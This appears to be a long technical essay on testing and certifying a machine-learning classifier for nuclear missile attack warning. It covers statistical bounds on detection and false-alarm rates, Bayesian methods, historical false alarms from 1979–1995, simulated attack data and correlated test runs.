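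They also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) found clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks would probably also tend to miss the same attacks, so adding the second might help little against an unfamiliar one.

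### How many trials without a miss

The direct way to support a claim about the complete system is to test it as a whole. Each trial presents the complete system with one attack, chosen at random from those the claim covers. A salvo of 300 missiles counts as one trial, not 300, of whether the system recognises an attack.

Let p be the true detection probability, which nobody knows. If the trials are independent, the chance of detecting n attacks in a row is pⁿ. Testers who have seen n successes and no misses can ask how low p could be before such a record would be surprising. By convention, they treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The lowest value of p that they cannot reject is therefore the one for which

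pⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower limit on detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

A classifier that detects each attack with probability p has a pⁿ chance of detecting every attack in n independent trials. With no trials, pⁿ equals 1 for every value of p above zero, so testers cannot reject even a classifier that almost never detects an attack. A system that misses a quarter of all attacks would detect ten attacks in a row more than 5% of the time. For large n, the highest miss rate consistent with a record of no misses is about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials.

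"95% confidence" means that a classifier too poor to meet the claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

With one miss, testers need 93 trials rather than 59 to support a claim of 95% detection, and 473 rather than 299 for a claim of 99%. They must also fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually pass a bad system. If engineers retrain the model after a miss, its earlier successes no longer count toward the total, because the retrained model is a different classifier.

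Detecting 299 out of 299 simulated attacks would support a claim of 99% detection for attacks drawn from that simulator, but the number of trials with real nuclear attacks would still be zero.

### Starting from a belief

Bayesian statistics offers a way to bring in other knowledge. The tester begins with a prior, which is a set of probabilities expressing how plausible each value of p seems before the trials. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed results and rescales the answer so that the probabilities add up to 1. The outcome is called the posterior:

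posterior for p ∝ prior for p × pⁿ

When n is zero, the last term is 1 and the posterior is identical to the prior.

A common family of priors has two settings, a and b, which work like counts of imaginary earlier successes and misses. After n real successes and no misses, the expected chance of detecting the next attack is (a + n) ÷ (a + b + n). Three hypothetical experts might start with the following settings.

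| Expert | No trials | 10 successes | 299 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (a = 99, b = 1) | 99% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Neutral (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Sceptic (a = 1, b = 9) | 10% | 55% | 97.1% |

After 299 successes the experts nearly agree and their starting opinions hardly matter, but with no trials they disagree as much as they did at the start. A certificate that gives the classifier a 99% chance of detecting a nuclear attack may therefore rest on correct Bayesian arithmetic and still reflect only the optimist's opinion.

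Even the neutral prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, affects the result. After n successes in n trials, its 95% lower limit is 0.05^(1/(n+1)), the same as the ordinary limit with one extra successful trial. With no real trials, the limit is 5%, which comes entirely from the prior.

### The 1993 results on very reliable software

Two papers from 1993 set out how little testing can establish about software that must almost never fail. Their main example was aircraft, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of this kind had prompted their earlier paper.

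Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant and that the test reproduces real operating conditions. Such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

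Repairing faults as they appear did not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six experimental programs to project how long this method would take to reach the target. Finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics. They assumed a constant failure rate, tests that represent real use, and an observer with no prior opinion. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

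chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure therefore has only a one-half chance of surviving another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting a million more is about 0.1%. They admit that such an observer is unrealistic, so they also asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours after it. In one of their examples, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test added almost nothing.

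Littlewood and Strigini were also doubtful about relying on a developer's reputation. If an observer started with no opinion and a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A contractor with eight successes out of eight would get 90%, and even that assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. They concluded that better statistics could not solve the problem, because there was too little evidence to analyse. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

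*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, though the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation guidance offers no method for predicting software reliability from development data because the results of the available methods did not merit confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation regulators required very low failure rates but then accepted good engineering practice in place of evidence that those rates had been achieved.

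In attack warning, by contrast, testers have enough time for the trials but no real attacks to use in them. A detection probability of 99%, or even 99.9%, is a modest target by aircraft standards. A computer could run 2,995 simulated half-hour attacks in about two months at normal speed, and much sooner at high speed. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet the one-in-a-billion target after 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test.

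### Conservative Bayesian methods

Conservative Bayesian inference, the main reply to the 1993 papers, still relies on prior beliefs. To avoid assuming more than they know, assessors state only the few beliefs that evidence can support. Many different priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. In their basic version, the assessor has confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the requirement. For the classifier, let g be the miss rate that its engineers aimed for and r the highest miss rate that the claim allows. After n successes and no misses, the least favourable confidence that the classifier meets the claim is

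θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

This worst case represents the view of a stubborn doubter. The doubter assumes that if the classifier meets its goal, it only just does so, and that if it misses the goal, it is only slightly worse than the claim allows. A shortfall that small is the hardest for tests to reveal.

For cars, the number of miles needed depended heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver needed 69 million, while one who was only 10% confident needed 476 million.

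The same formula requires fewer trials for the classifier. Suppose the claim is a miss rate of at most one in 100, and the engineers aimed for one in 1,000. With 90% starting confidence, 83 successes would raise confidence to 95%, compared with 299 by the ordinary method. With 10% starting confidence, 569 successes would be needed. With no trials, the formula reduces to θ, so the certifier who began at 90% remains at 90%. The method gives no support for any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many trials succeed.

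Conservative assumptions can increase the number of trials a claim needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. Starting from the neutral prior, an assessor needs 4,602 successes in a row. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000. They acknowledge that these partial beliefs still strongly influence the answer for extremely demanding claims. The calculations also assume that trials are independent; *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption.

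The analysis closest to attack warning is *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), which covers a program that decides whether to raise an alarm in a self-driving car. It tracks false alarms and misses separately. Whether the log records the type of error makes no difference until the program makes an error, but can then matter a great deal. In one case, where the assessor knows the type of error but has set no minimum rate for each type, a single error reduces the least favourable confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. Logs that record only "an error" hide this problem and can make a program look safer than the evidence allows.

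Salako and Muhammad's main formulas measure total errors as a share of all decisions, which would be misleading for attack warning. In peacetime the correct answer is always "no attack", so a program that always gave that answer would have a perfect record over millions of decisions but would miss every attack. They say their analysis can be extended to the detection rate itself, and the certifier of a warning system would need that extension.

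### Whether the prior evidence exists

An assessor who uses a conservative method must mainly justify the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, checks of simple safety components, and the share of similar systems that proved sound after long use. Salako and Muhammad add independent tests, robustness studies and structured interviews with experts, like those American regulators have used to assess risks at nuclear power plants. They also want an assessor who uses evidence from another system to argue that its task, sensors, threshold and operating conditions are similar enough.

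Much of this evidence could exist for detecting launches, because earlier software has done the same job with similar sensors for decades and testers can compare its output with known launches. But nobody can calculate what share of similar systems succeeded at recognising an attack, and experts who supplied a number would have nothing to check it against.

Simulated attacks help only as far as the certifier trusts them to resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues studied a comparable problem, how far a car's safe record in one city supports a claim about its safety in another. If the assessor was certain that the second city was no more dangerous, 69 million miles without a death in the first was enough for both. The car needed about 19 million more miles in the second city if the assessor was 99% confident of this, and about 170 million more if the assessor was 80% confident.

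Their formula also works with simulated attacks as the first city and real attacks as the second. Suppose a certifier is 90% confident that the classifier misses no more than one simulated attack in 1,000, and 80% confident that it does at least as well on real attacks as on simulated ones. Before testing, the worst-case confidence that it detects 99% of real attacks is 70%. About 150 simulated successes raise this to 73%, but further successes lower it, to 56% after 1,000. In the worst case, the classifier is nearly perfect on simulated attacks because they are too easy, and a long run of successes makes that explanation more likely. If the certifier could justify 99% confidence, instead of 80%, that the classifier does at least as well on real attacks, about 115 simulated successes would bring the result to 95%. The result therefore depends mostly on a judgement about the simulator that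 more simulated attacks cannot settle.

Running a simpler program alongside the classifier might provide stronger prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that a car's safety case could rest partly on a basic backup that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A warning system could have a short program that raises an alarm whenever the tracking data show more than a set number of missiles heading for the country, whatever the classifier reports. Engineers could check that program line by line, or prove mathematically that it follows its rule. This would justify a strong belief that the system would report a large attack that its sensors tracked correctly, but not one that began by blinding the sensors. The backup would also add its own false alarms to the classifier's.

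## Measuring false alarms in peacetime operation

No country has yet come under nuclear missile attack, so testers know that any alarm the classifier raises on past sensor data is false. They can therefore measure the false-alarm rate on real data, including data recorded during launches, sun glints and cable faults.

What they need is time. If false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate of f a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT). Setting this to 5%, as with the earlier limit for detection trials without a miss, gives the highest rate that fits a silent record:

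f ≈ 3 ÷ T

One year without a false alarm shows only that the rate is below about three a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in ten years takes 30 years without a false alarm, or 47 years with one. Observing many launches doesn't reduce the time needed. If the classifier processes 10,000 harmless events in a year without a false alarm, the upper limit on its error rate is about three in 10,000 events, which still allows three false alarms a year at the same volume. Running ten copies of the classifier side by side doesn't help much either, because all ten observe the same events.

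### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the classifier runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. Before the trial, testers write down what counts as an alarm, including how long the output must stay above the threshold.

Engineers then copy the sensor data to the classifier through a one-way link, so nothing can flow back into the working system. Without this separation, exercises and tests can interfere with live warning, as they have in the United States. In November 1979, exercise data got into the live warning computers. On 6 June 1980, NORAD was rerunning its live system to find a fault when the fault recurred, and bomber crews went to their aircraft in response. The duty crew keeps using the existing system and doesn't see the classifier's output, so the crew's judgements provide an independent record.

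The log should contain:

- the unprocessed data from each sensor, with times, so that engineers can replay any hour
- the exact version of the model, its threshold and the software around it
- the classifier's estimate every few seconds, including low values
- the message that each command post would have received
- which sensors and links were working, and when the classifier was off
- the launch notices that reached the crew, and what the crew concluded about each event

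Hours when the classifier was off don't count as alarm-free hours. Testers must also check that it was responding to its inputs and not stuck on "no attack", for example by comparing the launches it registered with a list from other sources.

Outputs below the alarm threshold show how close the classifier came to an alarm. If its output passed 0.5 fifty times in a year, 0.7 five times and 0.8 once, a tester should not expect centuries between alarms with a threshold of 0.9. This extrapolation works only for ordinary events, because a broken component can send the output straight from zero to its maximum.

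People who do not work for the developer should investigate each alarm. They should count a false alarm even if a cable caused it rather than the model, because an officer would have received the same false report.

The trial should last at least a year, because the sun's position relative to the satellites and the missile fields changes with the seasons. Familiar objects can also trigger false alarms in new sensors. In 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false warning, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. A few months of shadow operation would probably have revealed that problem.

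### Restarting the count after an update

As in the detection trials, the count of alarm-free time restarts at zero when engineers update the model. It should also restart if they replace a satellite or rewrite the software that relays messages. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list on the website GlobalSecurity and so a weak source, attributes Russian false alarms in 2012 and 2015 to separate warning programs that did not work properly together. Testing each program alone might not have exposed this problem.

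A warning system needs a new trial after a repair. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes a program change that engineers made after a false alarm on 3 June 1980. The change was supposed to catch the error if it happened again, but it failed to stop a similar error three days later.

Testers can still replay the old data through the new version. A replay shows how the new model handles past launches and sun glints, but not how the live hardware will behave. If engineers used an old false alarm to retrain the model and it raises no alarm when that event is replayed, this shows only that it has learned that example.

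Raising the threshold on an unchanged model is simpler, because testers can use the logged estimates to identify exactly which alarms would have disappeared and recalculate the count. But a threshold chosen to remove known alarms will perform better on the old data than on new data. Testers would also have to repeat the detection trials at the new threshold.

These rules limit what the makers of a frequently updated classifier can claim about its false alarm rate. If they update it every year, no version has more than one year of live operation, and a year without a false alarm can only support a claim that the rate is below about three a year. The Pentagon wants engineers to be able to reprogram AI weapons quickly, and a similar policy for warning software would keep each version's record short. To build a longer record, engineers could leave one version in service unchanged for years while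 its successor runs beside it in shadow mode, although new satellites would eventually force a change.

### American counts from 1979 and 1980

The best public figures on American alarms are more than 45 years old. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the telephone conferences in which command posts assessed signs of a launch. These conferences had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at the data. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

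| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate depends on which alert level is counted. Crews assessed a possible threat about 98 times a year and reached the next level two or three times a year, but they had never called the highest-level conference. People had stopped every false report before it got that far, so the zeros in the last row are weak evidence of how well the software worked alone. A certificate for the classifier has to state which level its alarm corresponds to.

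Official records differ on whether the alarm of 6 June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists one, Hart and Goldwater do not, and Brown's memo records only a missile display conference that day.

Two of the four threat assessments in the senators' count began with real objects. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine in an exercise, and one had an unusual range of possible impact points. In October 1979, a falling rocket body registered on radar as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him of a launch off Oregon, and that he wondered afterwards how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

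The other two false alarms, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, started inside the computer system. A classifier that judged every sensor reading correctly would not have prevented them. NORAD kept no records of such equipment errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. A certifier trying to show that new software was better than the old would have had no reliable figure for comparison.

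### The faulty chip of 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Screens at other command posts at first showed no missiles and later showed different numbers.

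Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different command posts did not match. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The cause was a chip in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. It had already done so on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds.

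NORAD's software did not check that outgoing messages matched the data, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts. A long shadow trial might not have revealed this weakness, because the chip could have worked without failing throughout the trial. But testers could have found it by changing a digit in an outgoing message on a separate test system and checking whether anything caught the error.

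GAO called the failure preventable and attributed it to the lack of checks on outgoing messages. NORAD then added such checks, gave its staff a display of the messages they were sending and changed the format of the line tests. It also got a separate test centre, mainly to keep exercise data out of the live system. In 1985 testimony, GAO put the cost of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of the fixes to the chip, test procedures and facilities at more than $16 million.

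### Sunlight in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by several more. The crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but could see no launches in the satellite's images. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The likely cause was sunlight. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected light. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up near the autumn equinox, and that high clouds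 over Montana could then have reflected bright light into the sensor.

This looks like what testers call a failure of validation. The equipment apparently worked as its makers intended, but they had not allowed for this behaviour of light and clouds. The Soviet military had formally accepted the system in December 1982, so September 1983 was its first autumn equinox in regular service. A nine-month trial from that date could easily have missed the problem, and even a full year would have revealed it only if clouds had been in the right place. Testers could have worked out when to look most carefully by calculating the sun's angle for every day of the year.

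The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight would not affect both views at once. Its engineers also changed the software, and over the next 15 years the warning system collected a large record of natural phenomena. A classifier's developers would want such a record for training, and testers would want to reserve some of it for testing.

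Podvig thinks the danger that the alarm would cause a war is somewhat exaggerated, because senior officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the Northern Lights. A Russian radar detected it and, by all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

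Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, an American missile launched from submarines, and found them very similar. When the rocket came into the radar's view, its burnt-out third stage was trailing behind it much as a Trident's first stage would. Its speed and height were also similar, and it dropped its nosecone at a similar point. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

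The software may have done what its designers wanted. Norway's advance notice of the launch probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site, a case of distribution shift. A shadow trial on the earlier launches could have run for years without raising an alarm and still not shown how the system would respond to this one.

Other tests could have found both problems. Engineers with the planned flight path could have run it through the warning program before the launch to see whether it raised an alarm. Testers could also have sent a practice notice from abroad and checked whether it reached the radar crew. These tests matter more if a classifier uses launch notices as an input, because one lost notice could cause it to raise an alarm over a harmless launch.

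President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his portable nuclear command terminal during the incident. Forden and colleagues accepted in 2000 that he had been directly involved, but Podvig, one of those colleagues, now doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day.

### How far to believe an alarm

Even an accurate false-alarm rate doesn't tell an officer whether an alarm is real. For that, the officer also needs the base rate. If a is the probability of an attack in a given period, d the detection probability and f the expected number of false alarms in the same period, then approximately

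probability that an alarm is real = ad ÷ (ad + f)

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, the classifier detects every attack, and it raises one false alarm every ten years. The probability that an alarm is real is then 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, even though most crews would never see a false alarm during a normal posting.

Better detection cannot change this, because the example already assumes perfect detection. For 99% of alarms to be real, false alarms must be 99 times rarer than attacks. If one attack is expected every 1,000 years, there can be only one false alarm every 99,000 years on average. To show this at 95% confidence, testers would need about three times that period, 297,000 years, without a false alarm.

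The base rate matters as much as the classifier does:

| Chance of an attack | Alarm is real, with one false alarm per 10 years | Alarm is real, with one false alarm per 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 a year | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 in one week | 84% | 98% |

Testing can help choose the column, though justifying the second one would take 300 years without a false alarm. The figure for the row has to come from someone's judgement of politics and of an adversary's intentions, because no test of the classifier can supply it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their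 performance significantly, but training cannot supply a record of past nuclear attacks against which to check an estimate of how likely the next one is.

A certificate can include a measured false-alarm rate, but it cannot describe an alarm as "99% reliable" without assuming a base rate. Any certificate that assumes one should identify who chose the figure and why.

Petrov reasoned in much the same way without the formula. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, which meant a low base rate, and he knew the new system's reliability was in doubt, which meant a high false-alarm rate. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. Podvig argues that Soviet operators' general distrust of their warning equipment helped them dismiss false alarms. A good certificate might weaken that distrust, and it would do harm if crews took a low false-alarm rate to mean that any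 alarm was probably real. But distrust can also be dangerous, and Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

### False alarms in a crisis

The 84% in the table comes from the same classifier whose alarms were real only 1% of the time in an ordinary year. In a crisis week with a 1% chance of attack, it would produce only 0.1 ÷ 52, or about 0.002, false alarms on average. The probability that an alarm was real would therefore be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.002), or about 84%. An officer would have good reason to take it much more seriously than usual, although there would still be about a one-in-six chance that it was false.

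This calculation assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times, which may well be wrong. If a regional missile war raised their number twelvefold, as in the earlier example, the 84% would fall to 30%. An adversary might also be jamming sensors or moving its forces in unfamiliar ways, and operators might be repositioning their own sensors to get a better view. Hart and Goldwater list such repositioning among the reasons for routine conferences, because it could make the system produce unusual data.

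There is little direct evidence on crises. In the American counts, conferences about possible threats came almost twice as often in the first half of 1980 as in 1979. The increase is too large to be chance if such events arrive independently at a steady rate, but the senators do not explain it. *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a 1981 newspaper report, cited officials as saying that the Pentagon's command computers had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade. Those failures were breakdowns, not false alarms, so they suggest only that computers may work worse during crises.

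Testers could mark the crisis weeks in the log and calculate a separate false alarm rate for them, but there would be few such weeks. Showing a rate below one false alarm per ten years of crisis conditions would take 30 years of crisis weeks (about 1,560 weeks) without a false alarm.

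## Building simulated and substitute test data

Testers can measure false alarms with the many harmless events in sensor archives, but they have to simulate the attacks. A simulated attack is a set of sensor readings, in the same format as live data, that shows what satellites and radars would record if an enemy attacked in a particular way. Engineers build it in stages, from the enemy's plan down to the brightness of single pixels. Each stage depends on an assumption, and a mistake in an early stage carries through to all the later ones.

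### From an enemy's plan to a sensor reading

The plan comes from a threat model, in which intelligence analysts describe an adversary's missiles, their locations and how they might be used. Analysts can count silos in satellite photographs and watch test flights, but they have to guess the launch order, the targets, the decoys and whether sabotage would come first. Their guesses become a handful of scenario families, such as a large salvo from silos or a small strike from submarines, and software varies the details within each family. All the later steps assume that a real attack would belong to one of these families.

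Another program then calculates each missile's flight in small time steps. At each step it adds up thrust, gravity and air resistance, and updates the missile's speed, position and remaining fuel. The equations are centuries old, but the thrust, weight and burn time of a foreign missile are estimates. Engineers also assume that the missile performs as it did in tests and makes no manoeuvres missing from the simulation.

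To turn the flight into infrared data, engineers need the brightness of the plume, which depends on the fuel, the altitude and the viewing angle. They subtract the light the air absorbs and divide the rest by the square of the distance to the satellite. A sensor model then adds blur from the lens, electronic noise, gaps between observations and any processing on board. A radar model does the same for echoes. These models usually describe healthy sensors, so tests that use them leave out the effects of enemy damage to the sensors.

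Engineers can lay simulated missiles over recorded backgrounds, which include clouds, sunlit ice, wildfires, aircraft and harmless launches. This assumes that the background during an attack would resemble the recordings, which may be false once jamming or nuclear explosions begin.

Finally, someone has to label the simulated events. They must decide whether one missile leaving its silo by accident counts as an attack and, if 50 missiles rise over three minutes, at what moment the classifier should recognise an attack. Running the simulation does not settle either question, and two testers who answer them differently will get different detection rates from the same runs.

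Engineers can also assemble a salvo from substitute events by taking recordings of 40 separate launches, shifting them in time and place, and overlaying them on a single scene. The result shows real plumes in an invented arrangement. This method assumes that launches do not affect one another, for example by overlapping in the image or overloading the tracking software. Using 40 copies of one recorded launch would add much less variety than using 40 different launches.

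### Checking a simulator against measurements

To validate a simulator, engineers choose a real event, such as a missile test, and enter the known missile type, launch time, weather and satellite position. Without looking at the sensor recording, they use the simulator to predict the missile's track, its burn time and the brightness of its plume second by second. They then compare the predictions with the recording, using error limits they set beforehand. If the simulator fails and they adjust it, they need a new event for the next check, because the adjusted simulator has been fitted to the old one.

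A realistic appearance does not guarantee that simulated images will train a classifier well. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) compared two French simulators of synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes received by a moving antenna. Without labels, the simulated images were difficult to tell from measured ones by eye. The team trained one group of classifiers on each simulator's images, using the same 3D models of ten military vehicles and the same learning method, and tested both groups on measured images. One group classified 81% correctly and the other 86%, even though the simulators share most of their physics and differ mainly in how they find and calculate reflections.

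Statistics can reveal differences between simulated and real images that the eye misses. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) compared artificial thermal images with real ones. Edge sharpness varied more than four times as much across the real drones, which heat unevenly, as across the simulated ones. The artificial images also lacked the automatic contrast stretching that real cameras apply to each scene, which differs between manufacturers. A warning satellite's onboard processing could create a similar gap if the simulator's builders did not know about it.

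A simulator might closely match 100 single launches and still misrepresent 200 plumes in one field of view. Recordings of regional salvos help with part of that problem, but no measurements exist for checking assumptions about the attacker's plan. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense tells testers to concentrate on how faithfully a simulation represents the system's performance and its environment, but a simulation could do well on both and still assume the wrong attack plan.

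### Why 1,000 runs may be worth ten

Once a simulator works, another run takes almost no extra effort, so a developer can easily report thousands of detected attacks. The earlier limits on detection probability assumed independent trials, but runs from the same scenario family are not independent because they share an attack plan, missile types and modelling errors. If the classifier misses one, it will probably miss others like it.

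Let r be the correlation between the results of two runs in the same family. At r = 0 the runs are independent, and at r = 1 every run in a family gives the same result. If the classifier misses 10% of attacks overall and r = 0.5, the chance that it misses an attack is 55%, rather than 10%, when it has already missed another in the same family.

The average of n independent results has a certain statistical variance. When the runs come in families of m, each run shares some of its luck with m − 1 others, and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing by that factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

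effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 1,000 runs in five families, m is 200. With r = 0.5, the factor is 100.5 and the runs are worth about ten.

| Scenario families | Runs per family | Total runs | Effective runs (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the classifier detects all 1,000 attacks and the tester treats them as independent, the 95% lower limit on its detection probability is 99.7%. With ten effective runs, it is about 74%. More runs in the same five families cannot improve this, because five families never provide more than 5 ÷ r effective runs. To reach 299 effective runs, the number needed to claim 99%, the tester would need about 150 families. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the families as a random sample of possible attacks,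 but analysts chose them.

Testers also have to estimate r. If the classifier missed nothing, they can't see whether misses cluster, but they can still examine its raw output. If its estimates are nearly identical within a family and very different between families, r is probably high.

Liiv and colleagues measured something similar in their 20,000 artificial images using the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a collection contains. A random 100 images scored 47, a random 1,000 scored 111, and all 20,000 scored only 135. When they cropped the images to show just the drones, the whole set scored about 23. The score measures visual likeness, not shared errors, so it cannot replace r, but a certifier could also ask for it for any test that uses a large number of runs.

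### A limit that more runs cannot lift

Even perfectly independent runs cannot make up for doubts about the simulator, as the conservative Bayesian example showed. A simpler calculation gives the ceiling. Let w be the probability that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, so that success in simulation does not carry over to real attacks. The overall chance of detecting a real attack is then

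(1 − w) × detection if the simulator is right + w × detection if it is wrong

With w = 20% and perfect detection in every run, the first term is 0.8 and the second is unknown. If the classifier would detect a quarter of real attacks when the simulator is wrong, the total is 0.85. But a cautious certifier has no evidence for that quarter and can vouch for little more than 0.8. A million more runs would not change either figure. To vouch for 99% on the same basis, the certifier needs w to be no higher than 1%.

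The 0.8 reflects uncertainty about whether the classifier is very good or possibly useless, which the first real attack would reveal. An officer should not take it to mean that the classifier will detect four attacks out of five.

Engineers can estimate w for single launches from how often a simulator's past predictions failed, but nobody has such a record for nuclear attacks. A second simulator can help, because wherever the two disagree, at least one must be wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both depend on the same intelligence reports. When Camus and colleagues trained classifiers on images from both of their simulators together, accuracy on measured images rose to 88%, less than two percentage points above training on the better simulator's images alone. They had expected the simulators' errors to offset each other, which can happen only where the errors differ.

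### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A classifier can also pass its tests and fail in use because the training data did not determine what it should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

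They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. Values of β = 1.1 and D = 1 give growth of about 10% a day, and so do β = 0.11 and D = 100. But in the model, 0.4% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and 69% in the second. A forecaster with only early data could not choose between them, and the forecast would depend on the software's arbitrary starting values.

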